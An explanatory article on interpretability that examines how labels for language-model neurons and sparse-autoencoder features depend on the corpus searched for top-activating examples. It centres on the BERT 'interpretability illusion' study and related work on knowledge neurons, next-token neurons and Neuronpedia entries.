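# How Neuron and Feature Labels Depend on the Text Used to Find Their Top Examples

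## How does a neuron or feature get its label?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what most of those numbers stand for. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside, try to find out afterwards. They often pick one of the numbers, collect the texts that give it the highest values, and describe in a few words what those texts share. Other people then use the description as the number's label. Because the texts come from a particular collection, the label may depend on that collection as well as on the model.

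### Neurons, directions and features

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. Every layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains a feed-forward network. This network multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a *neuron* as one of the numbers between the two multiplications. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labeled all 458,752 of them in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*.

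A neuron is one way to get a single number from a vector. Another is to choose a *direction*, which is a list of weights, one for each entry of the vector. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the products measures how far the vector points in that direction. A *unit* is anything inside a model, such as a neuron or a direction, that gives one number per input and that somebody might want to label. Its *activation* is the number it gives on a particular token or text, and people usually say that a unit "fires" when its activation is above zero.

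Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they fire on several unrelated kinds of input, so no single short description fits them. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents each concept as a combination of neurons and can therefore represent more concepts than it has neurons. This is possible because a thousand-dimensional space contains vastly more than a thousand directions that are nearly perpendicular and interfere with one another only a little, even though at most a thousand can be exactly perpendicular. If models do work this way, researchers need to find these directions and label them instead of individual neurons.

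A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that looks for such directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The SAE rewrites the model's vector **x** for a token as a weighted sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

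Each *i* indexes a *feature* (some papers call it a latent) with direction **d**ᵢ and activation *f*ᵢ(**x**). Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the total activation. The penalty pushes most of the *f*ᵢ to zero. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The sums captured at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors, so the features missed up to 35% of it.

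### From corpus to label

An SAE delivers features with numbers and no names. The usual way to name one, which works equally well for a neuron, goes like this:

1. Choose a *reference corpus*, the body of text to search, and cut it into excerpts. Choi and colleagues combined LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, with 10 billion tokens of web pages. They wanted both because their subject was a chat model that had first learned from web text.
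2. Run every excerpt through the model and record the unit's activation at each token.
3. Give each excerpt the highest activation that occurs anywhere in it, and sort the excerpts by that value.
4. Keep the first *k*. These are the unit's *top examples*, or exemplars. Templeton and colleagues drew the examples they display from the top 20 texts for each feature.
5. Describe what the top examples share. The description is the *label*. A person can write it, though nowadays another language model usually does.

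Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B can also take negative values, so Choi and colleagues took top examples from both the positive and negative ends. A neuron that responds to different text at each end gets two labels. One such neuron had its most negative activations on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

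Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line. Write *u* for the unit, *D* for the reference corpus, and *u*(*d*, *t*) for the unit's activation at token *t* of excerpt *d*. Then

$$T_k(u, D) = \text{the } k \text{ excerpts } d \in D \text{ with the largest } \max_t\, u(d,t)$$

and the label is a description of $T_k(u, D)$. The corpus is an argument of this function just as the unit is. Swap *D* for another corpus and the top examples may change although nothing in the model has. An input that *D* lacks cannot appear among them, however strongly the unit would fire on it. And more text only makes entry harder, since an excerpt from the top 20 of a small corpus keeps its place in a larger one only if fewer than 20 excerpts there beat it.

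The corpus can also determine whether a feature has any top examples to label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of mostly web text, through Google's Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of the features never fired. That share fell to 1% when they switched to the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the SAE's training data. Lengthening the RedPajama-v2 excerpts from 256 to 1,024 tokens also lowered it, from 15% to 5%. A smaller SAE for the same model, with about 16,000 features per layer, had a smaller share of rarely firing features on RedPajama-v2. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to particular datasets.

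These figures cast some doubt on the word "dead", which researchers use for features that never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens, and by that test about 65% of the features in their largest SAE were dead. Many of them may do nothing, but a feature can also look dead because the sample lacked text that activates it.

### Five bodies of text

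Four collections of text besides the reference corpus matter to a label, and all five can differ from one another.

| Body of text | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| The model's training text | Which concepts the model represents at all |
| The SAE's training text | Which features exist to be labelled |
| The reference corpus | Which top examples the writer of the label sees |
| The scoring text | How accurate the label appears to be |
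| The text the model meets in use | Whether the label holds where somebody relies on it |

The SAE's training text is easy to forget because the label doesn't mention it. The interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs for two Llama models on LMSYS chat data and removed a number of harmful features before release, most of them related to graphic descriptions of criminal content. Goodfire said these features reflected parts of the chat data. An SAE trained on encyclopedia articles would presumably have learned different features from the same model, and a search for top examples can only cover the features the SAE has.

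In some projects, two of the five are the same text. Templeton and colleagues took their top examples from the SAE's training data, and Paulo and colleagues used RedPajama-v2 both to train the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and to find top examples. Choi and colleagues split their mixture of chats and web pages into three equal parts, found top examples in one and kept the others for scoring. This guards against labels that fit only the excerpts their writer saw, but it doesn't test the labels on a different kind of text, because all three parts come from the same mixture.

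There is also no agreed reference corpus. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists five studies that labelled units in Llama-3.1-8B, each using a different corpus: RedPajama-v2, the mixture of LMSYS chats and web pages, SlimPajama, the Pile and C4. A difference between two published sets of labels for this model could therefore come from the choice of units, the method of description or the text.

### An entry in a public directory

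Most people who use labels look them up instead of making them, very often on Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin. In November 2026, the site let users search 50 million features and other vectors. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million neurons from 10 models, with labels from community researchers.

One example is feature 7705 in an SAE for layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote its first label on Neuronpedia, "refusal or disclaimer". A second label, by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, is longer and mentions safety boilerplate, explanations of policy and offers of resources. The page gives the feature's density as 0.020%, so it fires on roughly one token in 5,000. The page also lists words that the feature makes the model more likely to write next, including "Instead", "sorry" and "Furthermore".

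The page lists the reference corpus as "lmsys + oasst1", with 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. It combines the LMSYS chat collection with OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote. Every text in the search was therefore a conversation with an assistant. The label "refusal" fits what such a search would find, but the entry doesn't show whether the feature also fires when a character in a novel turns down an invitation or a bank declines a loan.

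According to Neuronpedia, the method that produced the first label gives the explainer (the language model that writes the label) the ten words that the feature most promotes, as well as 24 tokens around each highest activation. The ten words depend on the weights of the model and the SAE, so they would be the same for any corpus. For this feature they include "sorry" and "Instead", which fit the label and give it some support that doesn't depend on the choice of corpus.

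Other entries are based on much less text. For a Gemma 2 2B feature labeled "density of things", Neuronpedia lists a corpus of about 4.7 million tokens from the Pile. For a GPT-2 feature labeled "HTML tags and attributes", it lists about 3.1 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For a Llama 3.3 70B feature labeled "running large models", it lists only 1.3 million tokens of LMSYS chat, about a hundredth of the text used for the refusal feature. A user who compares labels across these models is also comparing across different corpora.

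Labels for the same feature can differ even when the corpus is the same. Neuronpedia has three labels for feature 284 in layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, each written by a different explainer, and the feature's page lists only one corpus. One label is about user interface design, another is "listing suggestions and options", and the third is about phrases the model uses to offer the user something. To find out how changing the corpus affects a label, researchers have to keep the explainer and its instructions the same.

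The last step leaves room for different labels from the same examples. In one entry, Neuronpedia mistakenly stored the explainer's deliberations in place of a label. The top examples included "fact-check" and "factsheets", but also "factories" and "factoextra", the name of a software package. The deliberations began with the idea of factual statements and moved towards the word "fact" with various endings. Both descriptions fit "fact-check", but only the second predicts that the unit will fire on "factories". The first would instead lead a user to expect it to fire on a sentence that states a fact without using the word.

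Such differences can affect practical decisions. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) names interpretability researchers and auditors as the people who rely on directories like Neuronpedia to understand, audit or steer a model. The refusal feature comes from Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools that Google DeepMind (2025) released in the hope that researchers would use it to audit and debug AI agents. Another Gemma Scope 2 feature is labeled "deception, lying, dishonesty" on Neuronpedia, again from a search of assistant conversations only. An auditor might want to watch that feature while an agent writes code or sends email, though its label didn't come from that kind of text. Neuronpedia's makers warned early on, in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, that the texts with the highest activations can mislead, so they let users test a feature on their own text.

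### Two questions to keep apart

A researcher can test whether a label depends on the corpus by keeping the unit and the explainer fixed, replacing the corpus *D*, and comparing the two labels. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this by hand in 2021 for BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that the apparent meaning of a unit changed from corpus to corpus.

Once a unit has a label, a researcher can test whether the label holds on other inputs by keeping it fixed and giving the unit new text. Karne did this with sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and found that features whose labels name a subject often failed to fire when the same content appeared in Serbian. Labels can also hold more broadly than expected. The feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge fires on pictures of the bridge, although their SAE was trained only on text.

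Whether a label changes with the corpus is a separate question from whether the unit fires on new text that fits the label. Suppose a polysemantic unit fires on apologies and on DNA sequences. A search of chat logs gives the label "apologies" and a search of biology papers gives "DNA sequences", yet the unit may fire on every new apology and every new DNA sequence. Conversely, searches of ten English corpora may all give the label "apologies" for a unit that never fires on an apology in Serbian.

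## What did the BERT experiment find?

Neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT appears to have a clear but different meaning in each of three sets of text. The questions from the website Quora that activate it most are about what a song means. The top Wikipedia passages are sentences that open with a date, and the top passages from novels are sentences about characters handling small objects. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) reported this example in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* as part of a larger test of whether the patterns in top examples hold when the corpus changes.

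### Four corpora and two annotators

BERT-base has twelve layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. It puts a special marker in front of every input, and the marker's vector can serve as a summary of the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this vector from the last layer for each of 624,712 sentences, without fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular task). The sentences came from four corpora, drawn from Quora, Wikipedia and novels.

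Bolukbasi and colleagues interpreted each of the 768 entries in the summary vector. They call these entries neurons, although many researchers use the word only for the numbers inside a feed-forward network. For each entry, they collected the top ten sentences from a corpus. Each sentence had only one vector, so they didn't need to take a maximum over tokens. The corpora held about 156,000 sentences on average, so a typical top-ten list contained one in every 15,600 sentences.

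Two annotators read lists of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Some lists came from neurons, some came from directions with random weights, and others contained sentences picked at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Share with a pattern | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| Highest activations of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 66–91% |
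| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 5–31% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The intervals in the last column come from Wilson's formula for a proportion, assuming the lists are independent.

Each of the 25 neuron lists apparently came from a single corpus, with between five and eight lists per corpus. The 80% therefore measures how often one list looks coherent. Testing whether a neuron keeps its meaning requires comparing its lists from different corpora, and the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. If every neuron had kept one meaning, the average could not have exceeded 1. If every neuron had changed meaning with each corpus, and 80% of lists had shown exactly one pattern, the average would have been 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The actual average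 is closer to 3.2 than to 1, so neuron 221 doesn't look like a rare exception.

### Why the random directions matter

The annotators found a pattern in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so people don't find a pattern in just any ten sentences. But they found patterns as often in the top sentences of directions that nobody had reason to think were meaningful as in the top sentences of neurons.

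Suppose an annotator sees a clear pattern in a list without knowing where the list came from. The pattern is good evidence against a random choice of sentences, because a neuron's list is nearly six times as likely to show one (0.80 / 0.14). For deciding between a neuron and a random direction, the ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{neuron})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{random direction})} = \frac{0.80}{0.82} \approx 0.98$$

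which leaves the odds almost exactly where they were. A researcher who finds a convincing theme in a neuron's top examples has thus learned that the activation sorts sentences in some orderly way. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this order to the geometry of BERT's vectors, in which neighbouring sentences tend to resemble each other whichever direction one chooses.

The experiment doesn't show that neurons in general are no more meaningful than random directions, because it tested entries of BERT's summary vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, distinguish between vectors whose individual entries have a special status and vectors whose entries don't. If a model applies only linear operations to a vector, one could multiply the vector by any invertible matrix and undo the change at the next step. The model's output would stay the same while every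 entry became a mixture of the old ones, so there is no reason to expect a single entry to stand for anything. Elhage and colleagues put the vectors that pass from layer to layer in this class, and BERT's summary vector is close to being one of them. The numbers inside a feed-forward network are different, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately.

On this account, we should expect entries and random directions to do roughly equally well in BERT's last layer, and feed-forward neurons might well have done better than random directions in the same test. The warning about top examples still applies to these neurons, because if a random direction can get a convincing label, a convincing label isn't enough to show that a unit of any kind is special.

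Experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found something similar. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who froze part of an SAE at its random starting values, or forced its directions to stay close to them, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automatic measure of how well labels predict activations, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. This is a looser comparison than the one in BERT because the partly frozen SAEs still learned a good deal from the model's activations. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who used SAE features to control a model's behaviour on a grammatical task. There, an SAE with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

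### How far the numbers can be trusted

The samples are small, at 25 and 33 lists. The data are compatible with neurons showing patterns about 20 percentage points more often than random directions, or about 20 points less often. The samples are still large enough to distinguish both groups from random sentences. A replication with several hundred lists could find a modest advantage for either neurons or random directions instead of a tie.

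The annotators also knew which corpus each list came from, which is a more awkward problem. An annotator who knows that ten sentences come from novels may look for things that characters do and describe a loose theme in terms that suit fiction. This could raise the average of 2.5 patterns per neuron, because the same vague regularity might get a different description in each corpus. It should matter less for the comparison with random directions, because knowing the corpus would help annotators equally with neurons and random directions. It hardly matters for an example like neuron 221, because questions about songs and sentences that open with a date differ in more than wording.

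Using a single summary vector also limits the result, because its units might depend on the corpus more than units on ordinary tokens do. Most published labels describe activations on individual tokens, where a unit may respond to one word regardless of the rest of the sentence. A summary vector has to reflect the whole sentence, including its topic and form. Google also originally trained BERT to use this vector to predict whether one passage follows another, and information about the kind of text may help with that task.

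The main results concern the last layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked briefly and informally at layers 2 and 7 and saw much the same thing, but they gave no annotation figures like those for the last layer.

### Do "knowledge neurons" contradict it?

In the same month, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) published *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, whose results on BERT-base seem to show the opposite. They looked for neurons that express particular facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, and reported that these neurons kept their meaning on text from the open web.

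Their units were feed-forward neurons, and they didn't choose them by reading top examples. They gave BERT sentences with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is", and scored each neuron by its effect on the probability *P* of the correct answer. The score adds up the change in *P* as the neuron's activation *w* rises from zero to its actual value $\bar w$:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

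For each fact, they then kept the neurons that scored highly on most of several differently worded prompts, which left about four. Pairs of facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no neurons. Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

To test the neurons on other text, Dai and colleagues collected web passages for 27,738 facts. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on passages that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer hidden. It was 0.019 on passages collected for only the first half and −0.018 on random ones. Among the passages with both names, the Dublin neurons were most active on those that called Dublin the capital and least active on remarks about visiting the city.

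In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, one reader gave four possible explanations for the paper's apparent conflict with the BERT study. The reader found it most plausible that knowledge neurons are more specialised than the average neuron. The difference could also come from the choice of text, the method of finding neurons or the choice of layer. The choice of layer seems a weak explanation, because Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in the top layers, close to where Bolukbasi and colleagues did their main work. The reader also noted that Bolukbasi and colleagues had tentative evidence that some directions keep their meaning across corpora, and suggested that knowledge neurons might be examples of these.

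The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because the web test did not search a large corpus for whatever activates the neuron most, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done. For each fact, Dai and colleagues ranked at most ten passages, all of which contained both names. Another participant in the discussion, whom others address as Paul, found the outcome unsurprising because a neuron chosen for its response to "Azerbaijan", "Baku" and "capital" together should respond less when one of the words is missing. The low average on random passages is some evidence of specialisation, but it could hide rare strong activations. If the neuron reached 6, about its level on the best Dublin passages, on one random passage in a thousand, the mean would rise by only 0.006.

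Paul also suspected that the neurons do other things, and that a direct search for neurons whose removal lowers the correct answer's probability would have found much the same ones. The formula supports the second suspicion, because $P(\bar w) - P(0)$ equals the drop in that probability when the neuron is set to zero. Some of the 29% fall therefore follows from how Dai and colleagues selected the neurons.

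Later work has been more critical of the idea that these neurons store facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls the thesis "at best, an oversimplification", partly because the same editing methods also change how a model handles certain linguistic phenomena. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), a rerun of the attribution method on 20 prompts repeatedly picked out the same neurons for unrelated facts. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring in at least 16 of the prompts, and setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. This procedure differs somewhat from that of Dai and colleagues, who compared prompts and kept only a handful of neurons per fact. Still, "capital of France" would be a poor label for a neuron that matters for facts involving Jupiter and gold as well as Paris, even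 if it fires reliably on sentences about France's capital.

### Neurons that predict a particular word

Another reply accepts the BERT result but argues that it should not apply to some neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models that write text one token at a time. When such a neuron fires, it makes the model more likely to predict one particular token next. Neo and colleagues found these neurons from the weights alone, by looking for feed-forward neurons whose output weights align closely with the vector for some token.

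They argue that a neuron for the word "go" is likely to promote "go" in any kind of text, and so should behave more consistently than the neurons in the BERT study. They also took their top examples from the Pile, which mixes code, books, academic writing and other sources. They checked 50 sets of top examples and found that every set drew on at least two of the Pile's component collections, and 36 drew on at least four. A pattern found across such varied text is less likely to be a quirk of one corpus.

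Both points have some force, but they support only the part of the label that describes what the neuron promotes. A neuron's output weights, like the promoted words in a Neuronpedia entry, don't depend on the corpus. But what activates the neuron can vary a lot, as their own examples show. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes "number". It gets input from one attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) in phrases like "peaked at number one", and from another in phrases like "account number". A search of music journalism might therefore suggest a label about chart positions, while a search of customer service emails might suggest one about identification. The label "predicts the word *number*" would be right in both cases.

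Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. They didn't search the Pile's components separately, which would have tested this directly. A mixed corpus can also hide the problem, because most of the top examples may come from the collection that produces the highest activations.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

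No published study appears to have repeated the annotation experiment, including its random directions, on individual tokens or on a newer model. Shi and colleagues cite the original figures in their September 2026 survey but mention no replication. Several later studies are relevant to parts of the experiment.

Elhage and colleagues ran the study closest to a token-level version of the BERT experiment. Evaluators looked at about 20 snippets for each of 660 feed-forward neurons, with the activations highlighted, and had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest ones. They didn't know which model a neuron came from. About 35% of neurons in ordinary transformers met this criterion, whereas annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the BERT lists. The stricter criterion may explain much of the gap. The study didn't test random directions. It also didn't change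 the corpus, so it can't show whether the successful labels would still fit the top examples from different text.

Elhage and colleagues knew of the BERT result and called most of their own interpretations tentative. In a model with only one layer, they could check a neuron's label against its output weights. For example, one neuron fired on base64, which encodes data as strings of mixed letters and digits, and its output weights made the model more likely to predict more base64. Neo and colleagues get the same kind of support from the weights of next-token neurons.

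Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, also studied BERT-base, but without a corpus. For each of 924 units across all twelve layers, they started from a random input vector and adjusted it step by step to raise the unit's activation as far as possible. The resulting inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. The best single word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 produced 1.3, or 3% as much. The optimised inputs didn't resemble words. For one unit in the top layer, the three nearest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting", and none was very near.

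Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single units don't stand for words, and that the most activating word is a poor guide to what a unit encodes. This fits the BERT study, whose units were also entries of the vectors that pass between layers. But no sentence could produce the optimised inputs, so they may not matter to a user who only wants to know how a unit behaves on real text. Baeumel and colleagues tested words one at a time, and whole sentences might come closer to the maximum activation.

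*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites the experiment as a reason to choose the reference corpus carefully or to confirm a label on more than one corpus. Researchers have since compared labels across corpora for SAE features, using language models in place of the two annotators.

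## Why does the same unit look different on different corpora?

Neuron 221 gives a sentence the same activation whichever corpus it came from, because BERT doesn't change between searches. The neuron's apparent meaning changes because each corpus supplies different sentences, and because a person has to interpret the top ten. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* proposes three causes: the corpora differ, BERT places similar sentences close together, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

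### Corpora occupy different regions

BERT's summary vector represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which divides the space with flat boundaries, to identify which corpus a sentence came from using only its point. The classifier was highly accurate. A two-dimensional map of the same points also showed a separate cluster for each corpus.

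Each corpus is like a cloud of sentences, each a point, and the unit is like an arrow. The top examples from a corpus are the points farthest along the arrow. If two clouds lie in different places, their farthest points do too, and those sentences may share only a high value on one of 768 numbers.

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, had already found that BERT separates kinds of text without being trained to do so. They averaged each sentence's token vectors and used an algorithm to group the averages into five clusters. With BERT-base, 88% of sentences belonged to the most common domain in their cluster, compared with 24% for a topic model, which works from word counts.

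Corpora that look alike can still differ. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb all come from the same web crawl and went through similar filters. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to identify which of the three a passage came from. It was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When the choice was between C4 and FineWeb, the model scored 88% and two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. Removing the formatting lowered the model's score to 72%, so layout explains only part of the difference. These results don't measure how far apart the corpora lie in another model's vectors, but they suggest that two groups could label the same model from two web corpora and not notice how much their texts differ. C4 and RedPajama-v2, which both appear in published work on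 Llama-3.1-8B, were among the easier corpora to distinguish.

A classifier can succeed by combining many small differences, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the corpora differ along any single unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured this more directly by comparing, for each neuron and each pair of corpora, the range of the top ten activations in one corpus with the range in the other. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other, so a search for the top ten in both corpora combined would have returned only sentences from the first.

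The same reasoning applies to SAE features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that an ordinary SAE feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, including regions where the researcher has no data. But the label describes a set of examples. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they looked for the most selective feature that fires on at least 70% of tokens beginning with a given letter. The one for *b* also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens from the same task, where 1 is perfect, but 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

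### Neighbouring sentences resemble each other

Separate regions explain why a unit's top examples would show different patterns in different corpora, but not why they should show a pattern in each one. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to local semantic coherence, meaning that sentences close together in BERT's space tend to be about similar things or have a similar form. If the sentences farthest along a unit's direction are close together, they will share something whatever that direction is.

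This isn't guaranteed, because ten sentences with high values on one coordinate could still be far apart on the other 767. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore tested whether top examples really are neighbours:

1. For each of a unit's top ten sentences, they found the ten nearest sentences in the full space, using the dot product as the measure of closeness.
2. They made a histogram of the closeness of top sentences to these nearest neighbours.
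3. They made a second histogram of the closeness of the top sentences to one another.
4. They divided the area the two histograms share by the area they cover together.

The result is the *locality score*. With *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ as the heights of the *i*th bars in the two histograms,

$$L=\frac{\sum_i \min(a_i,b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i,b_i)}$$

Two histograms with bars of 6, 4, 0 and 0, 4, 6 share an area of 4 and together cover an area of 16, so their score is 4/16, or 0.25. Identical histograms score 1. A high score means the top examples are about as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours.

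| Corpus | Mean locality score, units with a pattern | Mean locality score, units without a pattern | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.090 |
| Random Wikipedia sentences | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| Novels | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| All four | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |

The units that looked meaningful to annotators scored 2.6 times as high as the others, and they scored higher in every corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from local geometry. That conclusion seems too strong, because the scores are decent evidence that closeness contributes to the patterns but don't show how much of the effect it explains. A score of 0.026 is far from 1, so most top examples were much farther from one another than from their nearest neighbours. The absolute values are also hard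 to interpret because they depend on the width of the bars, and narrow bars from small samples rarely coincide. The group without a pattern was probably small too, since the published annotation counts show that both annotators rejected the lists of only three neurons and of no random directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that top examples could also be close together because the unit tracks one concept throughout the space. They rule this out for units whose pattern changes from corpus to corpus, because a single concept would produce the same pattern each time.

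Experiments on other networks make local coherence more plausible as a general cause. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the handwritten digits that most activated single units in an image network and those that scored highest along random directions. In both cases, the digits shared features such as a round stroke at the top.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label the features and test the labels. In the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, the labels did about as well as those for a trained model, though there was a clearer gap in the smallest model. In a control that kept the trained weights but gave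 each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared, the labels did little better than chance. So the labels could do well without learned weights, provided that the same token started from the same vector each time. Features in the random models tended to fire on just one or a few tokens, which is a cruder kind of coherence than BERT's but still enough to produce top examples that a language model can describe.

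### A few unusual sentences fill many lists

If an activation is a dot product, a sentence whose vector lies far from the rest has a good chance of producing an extreme value in almost any direction. A few such sentences could then appear among the top ten examples for many units and make those units seem related to the same odd topics.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found many of these outliers on Quora. In total, 4,551 different sentences filled the 7,680 places in the 768 neurons' top-ten lists. A question about the word "lolos" in a Dr. Dre song filled 56 places, one about songs like "The Dying of the Light" filled 40, and one about the inspiration for the television series *Skins* filled 32. These three sentences also had the greatest average distance from all the others. The most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of the places.

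This helps explain why the annotators kept seeing the same themes. Several neurons had top examples with nested quotation marks, while others had film plots or equations. Anyone who used only Quora to label BERT's neurons might have concluded that a surprising number were devoted to quotation marks.

But outliers can't be the main cause, because the illusion remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% of sentences, and again after they removed 10%. Some of the remaining sentences will still be the farthest along any given direction. Researchers sometimes guard against outliers anyway when writing labels. The labelling procedure in *FADE* (2025), for example, draws examples from the top 1,000 texts for a feature rather than only the highest. This avoids relying on a few unusual texts, but all 1,000 still come from the same corpus.

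### Annotators find patterns in random lists

The 14% of random lists that appeared to have a pattern are those in which both annotators found one. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that only one annotator found a pattern in another 38%. On average, a single annotator therefore saw a pattern in about a third of the random lists (14% plus half of 38%), compared with 84% for neurons and 91% for random directions. Requiring two people to agree removed many false patterns, and a label from one person, or from one call to a language model, has no such check.

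Six people shared the work, and some were much more inclined to see patterns than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another found 40 patterns in 25 lists. Luck in who got which lists could explain part of this nearly threefold difference in rate, but probably not all of it.

The annotators' imagination explains only part of the effect, since all six presumably imagined patterns as readily in random sentences as in top examples. The patterns in random lists were also weaker, covering an average of 5.1 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 in the top lists for neurons and 6.9 in those for random directions. Annotator error adds some spurious patterns and may split one vague pattern into several, but most of the regularity in the top lists is real.

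### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The order in a top list might still reflect something BERT represents throughout its space. To separate the possibilities, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global concept* has a direction along which sentences about mathematics become steadily more common, wherever in the space one starts.
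- A *dataset-level concept* has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- A *local concept* is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction makes them steadily more common.

Labeling a unit "mathematics" without naming a corpus implies that it represents a global concept. But the top examples can look the same in all three cases, because ten sentences from one extreme of the data don't show what happens in the rest of it.

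Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore looked at the full range of activations. They sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided it into fifths, and counted how often each token appeared in each fifth. A neuron-token pair passed if the count always rose or always fell from each fifth to the next. They used the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in all four corpora.

Five unequal counts can come in 5! = 120 orders, and two of these pass, so a pair with no real trend has a chance of 2/120, or 1.7%, in one corpus. For all four corpora, if chance works independently in each, the figure is

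$$\left(\frac{2}{5!}\right)^4=\left(\frac{1}{60}\right)^4\approx 7.7\times 10^{-8}$$

| Corpora in which the same pair passes | Share of pairs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23–30% | 1.7% |
| Two | 7–11% | 0.03% |
| Three | 3–4% | 0.0005% |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.000008% |

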